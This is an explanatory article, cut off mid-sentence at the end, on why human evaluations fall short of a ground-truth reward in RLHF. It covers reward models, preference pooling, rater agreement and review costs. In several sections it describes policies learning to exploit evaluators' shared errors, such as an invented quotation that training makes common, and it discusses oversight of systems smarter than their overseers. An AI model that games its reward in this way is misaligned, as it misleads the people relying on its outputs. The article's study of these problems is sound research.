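# Ground-truth reward and the limits of human evaluation

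## Ground-truth reward and how human evaluations stand in for it

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, some procedure gives that output a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A ground-truth reward is the score an output would get from a judge who made no errors and knew what the people who set the task really wanted. In chess, the rules determine this score. Most tasks people give language models have no comparable rules, so developers pay people to read outputs and say which are better. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, think human evaluations alone cannot provide a ground-truth reward for complex tasks, especially at the volume training needs.

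Suppose a city's transport department asks an AI system for a research report on whether electric buses would cost less than diesel ones over the next fifteen years. The system's policy is whatever turns that request into a report. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every report it could write. The ground-truth reward would be high for a report with sound cost estimates and sources that support its claims, and low for one that omits a fact that would have changed the decision. Nobody can compute this reward on the day the report arrives, so the developer trains on a proxy reward, which is any score that replaces the ground-truth reward in training. The number of citations would be a crude proxy, and a rating from someone who spent twenty minutes with the report would be a much better one. A decent proxy will roughly agree with the ground truth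 on most reports. Problems arise from the reports on which they disagree, such as a clear, well-organised one that relies on a battery price from the wrong year.

### From verdicts to a trained model

The usual way to turn human evaluations into a proxy reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used Atari games and simulated robots to work out the version that later systems build on. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model, and called the result InstructGPT. To get a starting model, they trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Hired contractors wrote most of the answers.

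The starting model then writes several outputs for the same prompt, and people called evaluators compare them. Each judgement, or verdict, can be a rating or a pass or fail, but in RLHF it is most often a choice between two outputs. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare two outputs more easily than they could score one, and that the comparisons were just as useful for training the system. At OpenAI, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors were mostly judging answers to other people's requests, so they had to infer what a customer wanted from the text alone. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the customer may have intended something else. Similarly, in the bus example, the person choosing between two reports has never spoken to the transport department.

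Even that many verdicts cover only a few of the outputs a model will write during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what evaluators would say about new outputs. It reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these numbers with choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

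Two reports with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scored report a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points predicting how often one beats the other. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it to make the verdicts they collected as probable as possible, which in practice means minimising the average of −log P over all the pairs. With a gap of 1, that loss is 0.31 when the evaluator chose the higher-scored report and 1.31 when they chose the other.

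*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that the formula assumes a hidden reward exists and that verdicts are noisy comparisons of it. Noise here means random error, which cancels when developers average many verdicts. Christiano and colleagues also included a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The formula has no term for systematic errors, which evaluators share and averaging does not remove. If 70% of evaluators prefer the bus report with the wrong battery price because it reads better, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.85 in its favour, and more verdicts only make that estimate more precise.

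Comparisons also discard how much better one output is than another. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example in their survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An evaluator always rates type A outputs at 1. The evaluator rates type B outputs at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value in the other 60% and rates them at 0. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives it a reward about 0.4 higher than type B's, although the evaluator's own ratings average 1 for type A and 4 for type B.

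Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any prediction, and a reward of 3 doesn't by itself mean that a report is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model on pairs it has not seen and on the behaviour it produces, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure. When Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups, reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models matched a contractor's choices about as often as another contractor did. These figures measure agreement with evaluators and don't show how often the evaluators were right.

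In the last step the reward model takes over the scoring. The policy, written π, produces outputs for new prompts (about 31,000 in the case of InstructGPT, with no human verdicts attached), and the training algorithm raises the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π₀ the starting model and β a weight that the developer chooses. The second part is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Take a report of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), let β be 0.1, and suppose training has made each token 1% more probable than it was. The logarithm adds up to about 20 and the penalty to about 2. The report has to score 2 points higher to make up for that, which on the Bradley–Terry scale is the distance from even odds to an 88% preference. (InstructGPT's full objective had a further term, which rewarded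 the model for still predicting ordinary text well.)

Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy learns to score well on the reward model while getting worse at what people wanted. The penalty measures distance from the starting model and contains no information about the truth, so the result depends heavily on the reward model. The policy that maximises the expression above multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), up to a common factor. With β at 0.1, one undeserved point of reward makes an output about 22,000 times more likely relative to the alternatives. Training pushes the policy towards that optimum but may not reach it. Developers can also repeat the whole cycle, collecting new human judgements of the new policy's outputs.

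RLHF clearly improves models. Evaluators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That preference alone doesn't show whether the answers were better or only more appealing to evaluators. Tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text provide stronger evidence, because evaluators could check the answer against the text. On those tasks, the share of outputs with invented information fell from 41% to 21%.

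### Algorithmic, human and beyond-human signals

How much a developer has to rely on human evaluations depends on the task. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal can come from. A training signal is information about how well the learner is doing.

With an algorithmic signal, a program can score the task, as in Go. With a human signal, no program can score the task, but a person can demonstrate it or judge it. The authors' examples are labelling images and driving "well". The remaining tasks are beyond human scale, meaning that one person can neither perform them nor understand the relevant information well enough to judge someone else's attempt. Examples include economic policy, the security of a large computer network and the design of a public transit system. For the transit system, the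 authors consider two ways to train a model and see a problem with each. The model could imitate human judgements of rival designs, but those judgements may be far from the best available. It could instead learn from how transit systems perform, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

A real task usually mixes these. In the bus report, a script can check that the columns of the cost table add up, and a reader can say whether the summary is clear, but no single reader may be able to tell whether the fifteen-year forecast is sound. A single verdict on the whole report combines all three judgments, and the parts a reader can judge easily are likely to influence it most.

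An algorithmic signal can still depend on people. A program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct answer, but somebody had to supply that answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that scoring is automatic once such a target exists, but every new task needs a new target, which is expensive in expert fields. Open-ended tasks may have several good answers and standards that vary with context.

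"Beyond human" here also means beyond what one person can do with the methods available at the time. The 2018 paper proposed extending this limit through iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of the model being trained. Its experiments used toy problems and replaced the person with a hand-written program, so they don't show whether people can split up real tasks the way the method requires.

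### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

A more recent vocabulary sorts tasks into "crisp" and "fuzzy" by how clear their standards are. The alignment researcher Jan Leike introduced it in "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a November 2024 essay on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, develops it further. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria on which experts agree. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

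Fuzziness by itself does little harm to human evaluation. Almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even though hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes it one. The harm comes when a task is hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues use this distinction to explain that language models already write well because readers judge writing reliably enough to train on, even though writing is fuzzy. They see no reason to expect the same success where readers judge badly.

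They reserve the label "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks, although people misjudge crisp ones too. A careful reader can miss a subtle gap in a long proof, but a proof checker can take the reader's place. When a task is both fuzzy and hard to supervise, there is no such checker, and the reader's approval is weak evidence.

The history of science shows that expertise alone doesn't prevent shared errors. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They had decent reasons to think that a wave needs a medium, but they were wrong, and polling more physicists in 1880 would have made the error look better established. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 overturned the belief.

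### How the claim developed

The claim about human evaluation began as a complaint about how much time it takes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that cleans offices. Its real objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. No user will do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible, and those signals miss things. They called this problem scalable oversight and looked for ways to get more out of a few careful evaluations. In this version of the claim, careful human evaluation is the ground truth, but there is too little of it.

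Two years later, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei made the stronger claim that some tasks are beyond human scale, so that a few more hours of inspection would not produce a sound judgement. The meaning of "scalable oversight" changed accordingly, and researchers now mostly use the term for methods meant to keep supervision accurate when the supervised system outperforms its supervisors.

Casper and colleagues separate the limits of RLHF that better practice could address from those they consider fundamental. The tractable limits include careless mistakes, individual evaluators' biases, and evaluators seeing only part of what matters. The fundamental limits include that people cannot evaluate difficult tasks well, even with full information and plenty of time, and that outputs can mislead evaluators. Casper and colleagues add that a reward model learns from human approval, which differs from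 a ground-truth rating of how desirable an output is.

In their survey, the authors call a problem "fundamental" only if overcoming it would require a method that no longer counts as RLHF, and they describe this line as soft. The classification is therefore evidence that raw human verdicts aren't enough for training, but it doesn't show that people with better tools would also fail.

Versions of this claim are now common. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic writes that overseeing a system smarter than its overseers is hard because there is no way to obtain ground truth. Bowkis and colleagues write that on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks human approval "does not indicate correctness". According to the 2026 review *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, human supervision scales poorly when an AI agent acts faster than a person can review or works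 outside the reviewer's field. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise treats scarce supervision and supervisors less capable than the system as parts of one problem.

People can accept the claim and still be optimistic. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that researchers could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reading their transcripts, and that the hard version of the problem had not yet arrived. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, also at Anthropic, agreed that people could still read and understand those models' outputs. He reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year's work, but was more optimistic than he had ever been. He thought researchers need only build an AI system that does alignment research about as well as they do, and that they can check such a system because alignment research is their own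 field.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether people will have good help in judging future systems by the time they need it. One reader of Hubinger's essay objected that an aligned model can supervise a slightly smarter successor, which can then supervise the next. Hubinger replied that this is the main plan, but that the gap between one model and the next may keep growing, and that Anthropic still relied heavily on direct human review. Neither argued that unaided people could judge every future system.

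### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on human evaluations alone combines four claims:

1. Verdicts are too few. People can judge only a small share of the outputs that training generates.
2. Verdicts contain systematic errors. On some tasks evaluators make the same mistakes, and adding evaluators does not remove them.
3. Training exploits those errors. It shifts the policy towards outputs that evaluators overrate.
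4. The verdicts themselves do not reveal the errors. Someone who has only the verdicts cannot tell which of them are wrong.

These claims are independent, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The scarcity of human verdicts matters little if a reward model can generalize accurately from a small set of them to new outputs. Researchers can test this in settings where the true reward is known, such as an Atari game, by hiding the score from the learner and measuring how many comparisons it needs to play well. If scarcity were the whole problem, the 2016 example of the cleaning robot would describe it accurately, and money and better statistics would help a great deal.

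To find systematic errors, researchers need tasks whose answers they know but the evaluators don't. They learn more from whether different evaluators err on the same items and in the same direction than from the overall error rate. Researchers can still train a good reward model on verdicts if 20% are wrong at random. But if 20% are wrong because every evaluator trusts confident prose, the reward model will learn to reward confident prose.

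Shared errors could still be fairly harmless if they were rare and the policy never produced outputs near them. The model would then be only somewhat worse than it might have been. Researchers can test whether optimisation pushes the policy towards these errors by tracking the proxy reward and an independent measure of quality during training, and checking whether the two diverge.

The last claim determines how serious the other three are. If wrong verdicts left a recognisable trace, such as evaluators always disagreeing where they were likely to be wrong, a developer could find those verdicts and discard or correct them, and RLHF would need only routine fixes. If wrong verdicts leave no trace, the developer of the bus-report system sees satisfied evaluators, a reward model that predicts their choices well, and a reward that rises throughout training, whether or not the battery prices are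 right.

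## When a human verdict is the standard and when it is only evidence

One objection to the case against human evaluation is that human verdicts can't be wrong, because there is no standard beyond them. Developers want AI systems to do what people want. On this view, if people read two reports and choose one, that one is better.

For some questions, a human verdict is the standard. Suppose someone asks for a condolence note in a formal and a warm version and prefers the warm one. That choice settles which tone this reader prefers, and an etiquette expert who disagrees has misunderstood the question. But if the same person asks for code for a login page and approves it, the code is still insecure if it lets an attacker read the password database. The reader's approval is only evidence that the code is secure, and its value depends on how well the reader can spot such holes.

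Most complex tasks contain both kinds of question. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI systems on work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare outputs such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Graders considered structure, style and format as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for aesthetics such as slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy, including correct calculations. A grader's preference for one spreadsheet over another therefore reflects both taste and arithmetic, and a reward model trained on it receives only the combined judgment. In the bus report, how heavily to weigh a wrong battery price against a clear summary depends on what the transport department plans to do with the report.

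### Three candidates for the ground truth

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as the ground truth. The simplest candidate is the verdict a person actually gave. If that is the standard, human evaluations provide a ground-truth reward by definition for every output that somebody has judged. The only remaining problem is scarcity, because a reward model still has to predict the verdicts on outputs nobody has judged.

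Evaluators treat their own verdicts as fallible. Someone who approved the bus report and then learns that the battery price came from the wrong year will usually admit that the approval was a mistake from the start. People also come to regret things they approved of. If their original verdicts determined what was good, they would have nothing to correct.

A better candidate is the informed verdict, the one the evaluator would reach with full information and unlimited time. This standard still comes from people, and it explains why they withdraw verdicts. Human evaluation then falls short to the extent that a twenty-minute verdict differs from the one the same person would reach after checking everything. The two would barely differ for the condolence note, but they could differ greatly for a fifteen-year cost forecast. Nobody can measure that difference directly, because nobody has given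 the informed verdict.

The informed verdict is also hard to define. No one can take in all the relevant information at once, so somebody has to select and order it, and a different selection may lead to a different verdict. If an AI system prepares the material, it can influence the standard people use to judge it. Unlimited time would also change the evaluator. After ten years of studying bus fleets, a councillor would know far more about batteries but might no longer care whether a summary is readable, which still matters to the other councillors. Two such evaluators could also still disagree after learning everything relevant.

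More information and time may not be enough for an evaluator to judge the difficult tasks that Casper and colleagues count among RLHF's fundamental limits. The definition would then also have to give the evaluator more skill. With enough skill, "the verdict this person would reach" means "the right answer", and the definition no longer explains what makes the answer right.

People's choices may not reveal the informed verdict either. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results. If an option succeeds half the time and the user mistakes 40% of failures for successes, the option seems to succeed 70% of the time. The user then behaves exactly like someone who sees results accurately and whose option does succeed 70% of the time. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can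 do no better than guess which of these users is choosing. Confirmation bias, in which people discount the failures of options they already trust, is easier to detect. The observer can make a trusted option fail many times in a row, and a biased user will keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have abandoned it.

The remaining candidate for the standard is a fact that doesn't depend on any evaluator, such as whether the code has an exploitable hole or what the buses will have cost after fifteen years. The case against relying on human evaluation is strongest here, because every evaluator can be wrong at once. But facts cover only part of most tasks. They don't determine the best tone or how much weight each part should get, and sometimes several facts answer the same question. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation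 of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963, so either year can be right depending on what the question means.

A ground-truth reward for the bus report therefore needs both independent facts and informed preferences. The objection holds for informed preferences but not for the report as a whole, because an error about one fact is enough to make the overall verdict mistaken.

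### Pooling verdicts from people who want different things

Even on a pure matter of preference, a developer has to decide whose verdict is the standard. RLHF usually pools many people's verdicts and fits one reward model to them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's identity, the instructions the evaluator followed, or a lapse of attention. They prove that when every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by how often each wins against the others. This rule, which voting theorists call the Borda count, can rank options differently than average benefit would.

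Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to them while B is worth 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them while A is worth 0. If everyone picks the answer they like better, A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though its average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B. The reward model therefore scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy for that reward makes A about 58 times more likely relative to B than it was in the starting model. The arithmetic is much the same as in Casper and colleagues' example of the evaluator who often overlooks an output's value, except that the hidden context here is who the evaluator is rather than what the evaluator noticed.

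RLHF doesn't always follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking can be wrong even when most people prefer the better option in every pair. Suppose 60% of people value X, Y and Z at 10, 1 and 0, and 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. X beats each rival by 60 to 40 and has the highest average value, 6 against 1.4 for Y. But everyone prefers Y to Z, which raises Y's overall win rate to 70%, above X's 60%, so the reward model ranks Y first.

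More comparisons don't help. If B were worth 1 instead of 10 to the 40% who prefer it, its average would drop to 0.4, below A's, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't identify the average. They also show that the ranking by wins matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context makes people's values vary in the same way for every option.

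Their experiment used comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions, half asking which answer was more helpful and half asking which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts. Training on both halves raised this to 25.1%. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

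Average benefit isn't obviously the right standard either. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues that favours it, a college-admissions chatbot learns to say little about grants for poor students because most of its users are well off and prefer other content. But they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Choosing between the two rules requires a value judgement that comparison data can't supply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference".

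A developer who does want to maximize average benefit needs to know how strongly people prefer one option to another. Inconsistent choices can show this if people waver more when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that they do and find that the inconsistency is of limited help. If users pick the best possible option over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and each user provides one comparison, then for every training method there is some population for which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average benefit. That is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

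*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that the correct ranking can be recovered if each user compares the same pair several times. Real data rarely include such repeats. In January 2024 the chatbot-comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The proof also assumes that a user's repeated choices are independent, but someone who has just chosen one option will probably choose it again.

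How consistently people prefer one answer to another is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, just as they will prefer one without dangerous medical advice. They instead had five people state how much they would pay for the better answer in over 25,000 pairs, which took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The amounts therefore aren't just noise, although a model should do better on the kind of data it was trained on. No one actually paid, and they rescaled each person's amounts to a common spread, so someone who cares more about everything counts no more than anyone else. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous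 Preferences* (2026) tries a signal that is easier to collect, the speed of the choice, on the theory that people decide faster when they care more.

### How often evaluators agree, and what that shows

Evaluators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. Chua and colleagues looked for differences in what people want by letting them accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt's answers. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority acceptance. This is weaker evidence for distinct, equally valid viewpoints than it appears, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same pattern for about 80% of prompts.

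Measured agreement between evaluators depends heavily on the question they are asked. In GDPval, two experts comparing whole pieces of work agreed 70.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected from coin tosses. If one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement. The experts judged carefully, taking over an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI's AI judge agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so it may fall as models improve.

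In *MKA*, a Google DeepMind test of professional work with visual material, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to narrow pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a computed value is correct. Three experts judged each output, and they agreed 99.8% of the time. The researchers expected such high agreement because another expert had already written the required values into the criteria. The figure covers 50 tasks and only the more heavily weighted criteria.

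Overall verdicts on research papers are far less stable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. In 2014 and 2021, two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

Shared rules can raise agreement. On one business case in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), trained graders who had each written their own marking scheme gave scores ranging from 0% to 100%. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts classified types of source using written standards that others had developed, and their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But shared rules can raise agreement without making graders more accurate. For example,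 graders told always to prefer the longer report would agree almost perfectly, whether or not that report was better.

Agreement between graders reveals little about their accuracy. Suppose every GDPval comparison had one right answer and no ties were allowed. Two graders who agree 70.8% of the time disagree on the other 29.2%, and in each disagreement exactly one of them is wrong. If they were right whenever they agreed, their average accuracy would be 85.4%. If they were wrong whenever they agreed, it would be 14.6%. If they made mistakes independently and did better than chance, it would be about 82%, but we can't tell from the agreement rate whether the mistakes were independent. Low agreement limits average accuracy, but graders can agree often and still be mostly wrong, because they can share an error. The calculation doesn't apply to questions of taste, where graders can disagree and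 both be right.

Developers commonly choose an AI judge by merging several human ratings into one "correct" label and picking the judge that matches it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) finds that when the criteria are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle, this method can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

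Expert reviewers can miss many faults even on a technical question, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. To build it, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems for faults such as tests that reject correct solutions, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500, in which at least six engineers reviewed each problem and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked problems that one of its models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower, but those flaws alone affect about 16% of the 500. The engineers were also making human judgements, but they had more time and could use a model's failures to see where to look. Some of their findings are easy for anyone to confirm. For example, one test required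 a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.

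## How many evaluations training needs and what they cost

The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified had to check 138 problems. Training requires far more evaluations, because the training algorithm needs a score for every output it learns from.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs many evaluations because the model writes a group of outputs for each prompt and every output needs a score. The algorithm takes each output's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. It then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. With 31,000 prompts, about as many as in the last step of InstructGPT's training, and 32 outputs per prompt, the algorithm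 needs 992,000 scores.

If people supplied all the evaluations, reviewing a million outputs at 30 minutes each would take 500,000 hours, or 250 working years of 2,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $25 million, which a large AI company could afford. The reviews would also delay training, because the algorithm has to update the model on one batch of outputs before the model writes the next. With 500 outputs per batch, there would be 2,000 batches. Even if 500 reviewers were on duty day and night, the half-hour waits would add up to 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.

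Real sets of human judgements, such as the 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT, are smaller, and most consist of much quicker judgements. At half an hour each, even LM Arena's 240,000 votes would have taken one person 60 years of full-time work. Ranking saves some reading, since someone who ranks nine outputs reads only nine texts but produces 36 pairwise comparisons. Because these comparisons share outputs, they contain less information than 36 comparisons of separate pairs of outputs.

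### Longer tasks take longer to judge

Half an hour, though long for evaluating a chatbot's answer, is very little for evaluating a week's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest such horizon of any public model at about 27 hours. It was about one hour in March 2025.

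Assume that judging an output takes a tenth as long as doing the task. GDPval suggests that this is about right: its experts spent over an hour on two pieces of seven-hour work, or at least a fourteenth of the task for each piece. A million outputs then require:

| Length of task | Review time per output | Total hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 100,000 | 50 |
| 5 hours | 30 minutes | 500,000 | 250 |
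| 27 hours | 2.7 hours | 2,700,000 | 1,350 |

At $100 an hour for experts, review alone would cost $270 million for one training run on the longest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold per year. If training tasks grew at that rate, the bottom row would reach about 13,500 working years by late 2027.

These horizons are rough estimates. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR estimated that correcting for noise in the human completion times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applying that factor to the bottom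 row gives a range of about 590 to 3,100 working years. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The table may also overstate the need for human judges. The time horizons come from tasks with answers that a program can check, so nobody has to read a million attempts at them. The 27 hours indicate how much work a model can put into one output, and people have to judge such outputs only when no program can. METR also included some tasks that people had to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that the METR researchers who scored these evaluations considered none of them useful.

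### Review of AI-written code

Software companies already face a version of this problem, because people usually review code before it goes into use and AI agents now write a lot of it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per change rose 105.9% over one year and changes per developer rose 51%, so the amount of code per developer roughly tripled. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

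Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, provide the best evidence that slow review limits what companies gain from AI. They compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made engineers more productive at coding, but part of the gain did not show up in the firms' software output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back for revision. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update of the study, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff sees the update as further evidence that AI is producing code faster than developers can read it.

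Surveys point the same way, though they are weaker evidence. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at one large software company, in which those who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up. AI review may still help, since the teams with the longest queues may be the ones that turn to it.

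*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that code contributions waiting for review at Apache DataFusion, an open-source system for querying data, rose from about 300 in summer 2026 to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 in under three hours. Lamb, who reviews code for the project, thinks most of the new contributions came from short prompts to AI agents, with little or no human review, and so took far less effort to create than to check. The maintainers now limit most contributors to three open submissions at a time.

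The time a review takes can vary, however. In one case Lamb objected to a contribution of more than 1,200 lines because its effects were hard to verify. The accepted version had 191 lines and made the change in behaviour easy to see. Model developers could also ask for outputs that are quick to check, but someone would still have to notice what those outputs leave out.

Reviewers may also get worse when they are overloaded. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks correct and passes its tests, and because real scrutiny takes too much effort. Lamb sees more maintainers approving code, apparently just because an AI agent approved it. If overload does make reviewers worse, asking the same people for more verdicts lowers the quality of each one, and a developer may do better with a few careful verdicts.

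### How a reward model spreads a few verdicts

Developers avoid most of this cost by training a reward model. They pay for a limited number of human verdicts once, and the model then scores new outputs with little computation. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano, Leike and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. With about 700 comparisons, each taking a person a few seconds, simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did when trained on the true reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave good results in some games and poor ones in others. The scarcity of human verdicts can therefore be quite manageable by itself, at least when evaluators can see what matters in a clip of one or two seconds.

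The savings depend on the reward model's predictions for outputs that nobody judged. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 of "bad extrapolations from limited samples". Training makes extrapolation harder because it changes which outputs the reward model has to score.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's bus reports contains an invented quotation from a transport engineer. OpenAI's contractors ranked somewhere between 132,000 and 297,000 outputs. A collection of that size would include only about 13 to 30 reports with such a quotation, which gives the reward model very little to learn from. Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives these reports one extra point of reward. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy would raise their share of all reports from 0.01% to 69%. The reward model may have predicted the evaluators' choices very well on the original reports and still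 be wrong about most of the new ones.

Christiano and colleagues saw a simple case of this in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some systems learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, which led to very long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better because evaluators then saw what the current policy was doing. Developers therefore collect new evaluations as the policy changes, so the cost of a reward model is not really a one-off.

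### Random audits with perfect evaluators

A developer who had perfect evaluators, but too few of them, wouldn't need to extrapolate at all. The developer could pick a random fraction p of the outputs, have the evaluators score those, divide each score by p, and give every other output a reward of zero. An output that deserves a reward of R then receives R/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its average reward is

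p × (R/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = R

which is exactly what it deserves. The price is noise. The average of the squared reward is p × (R/p)² = R²/p, and subtracting R² gives the variance for a fixed reward R:
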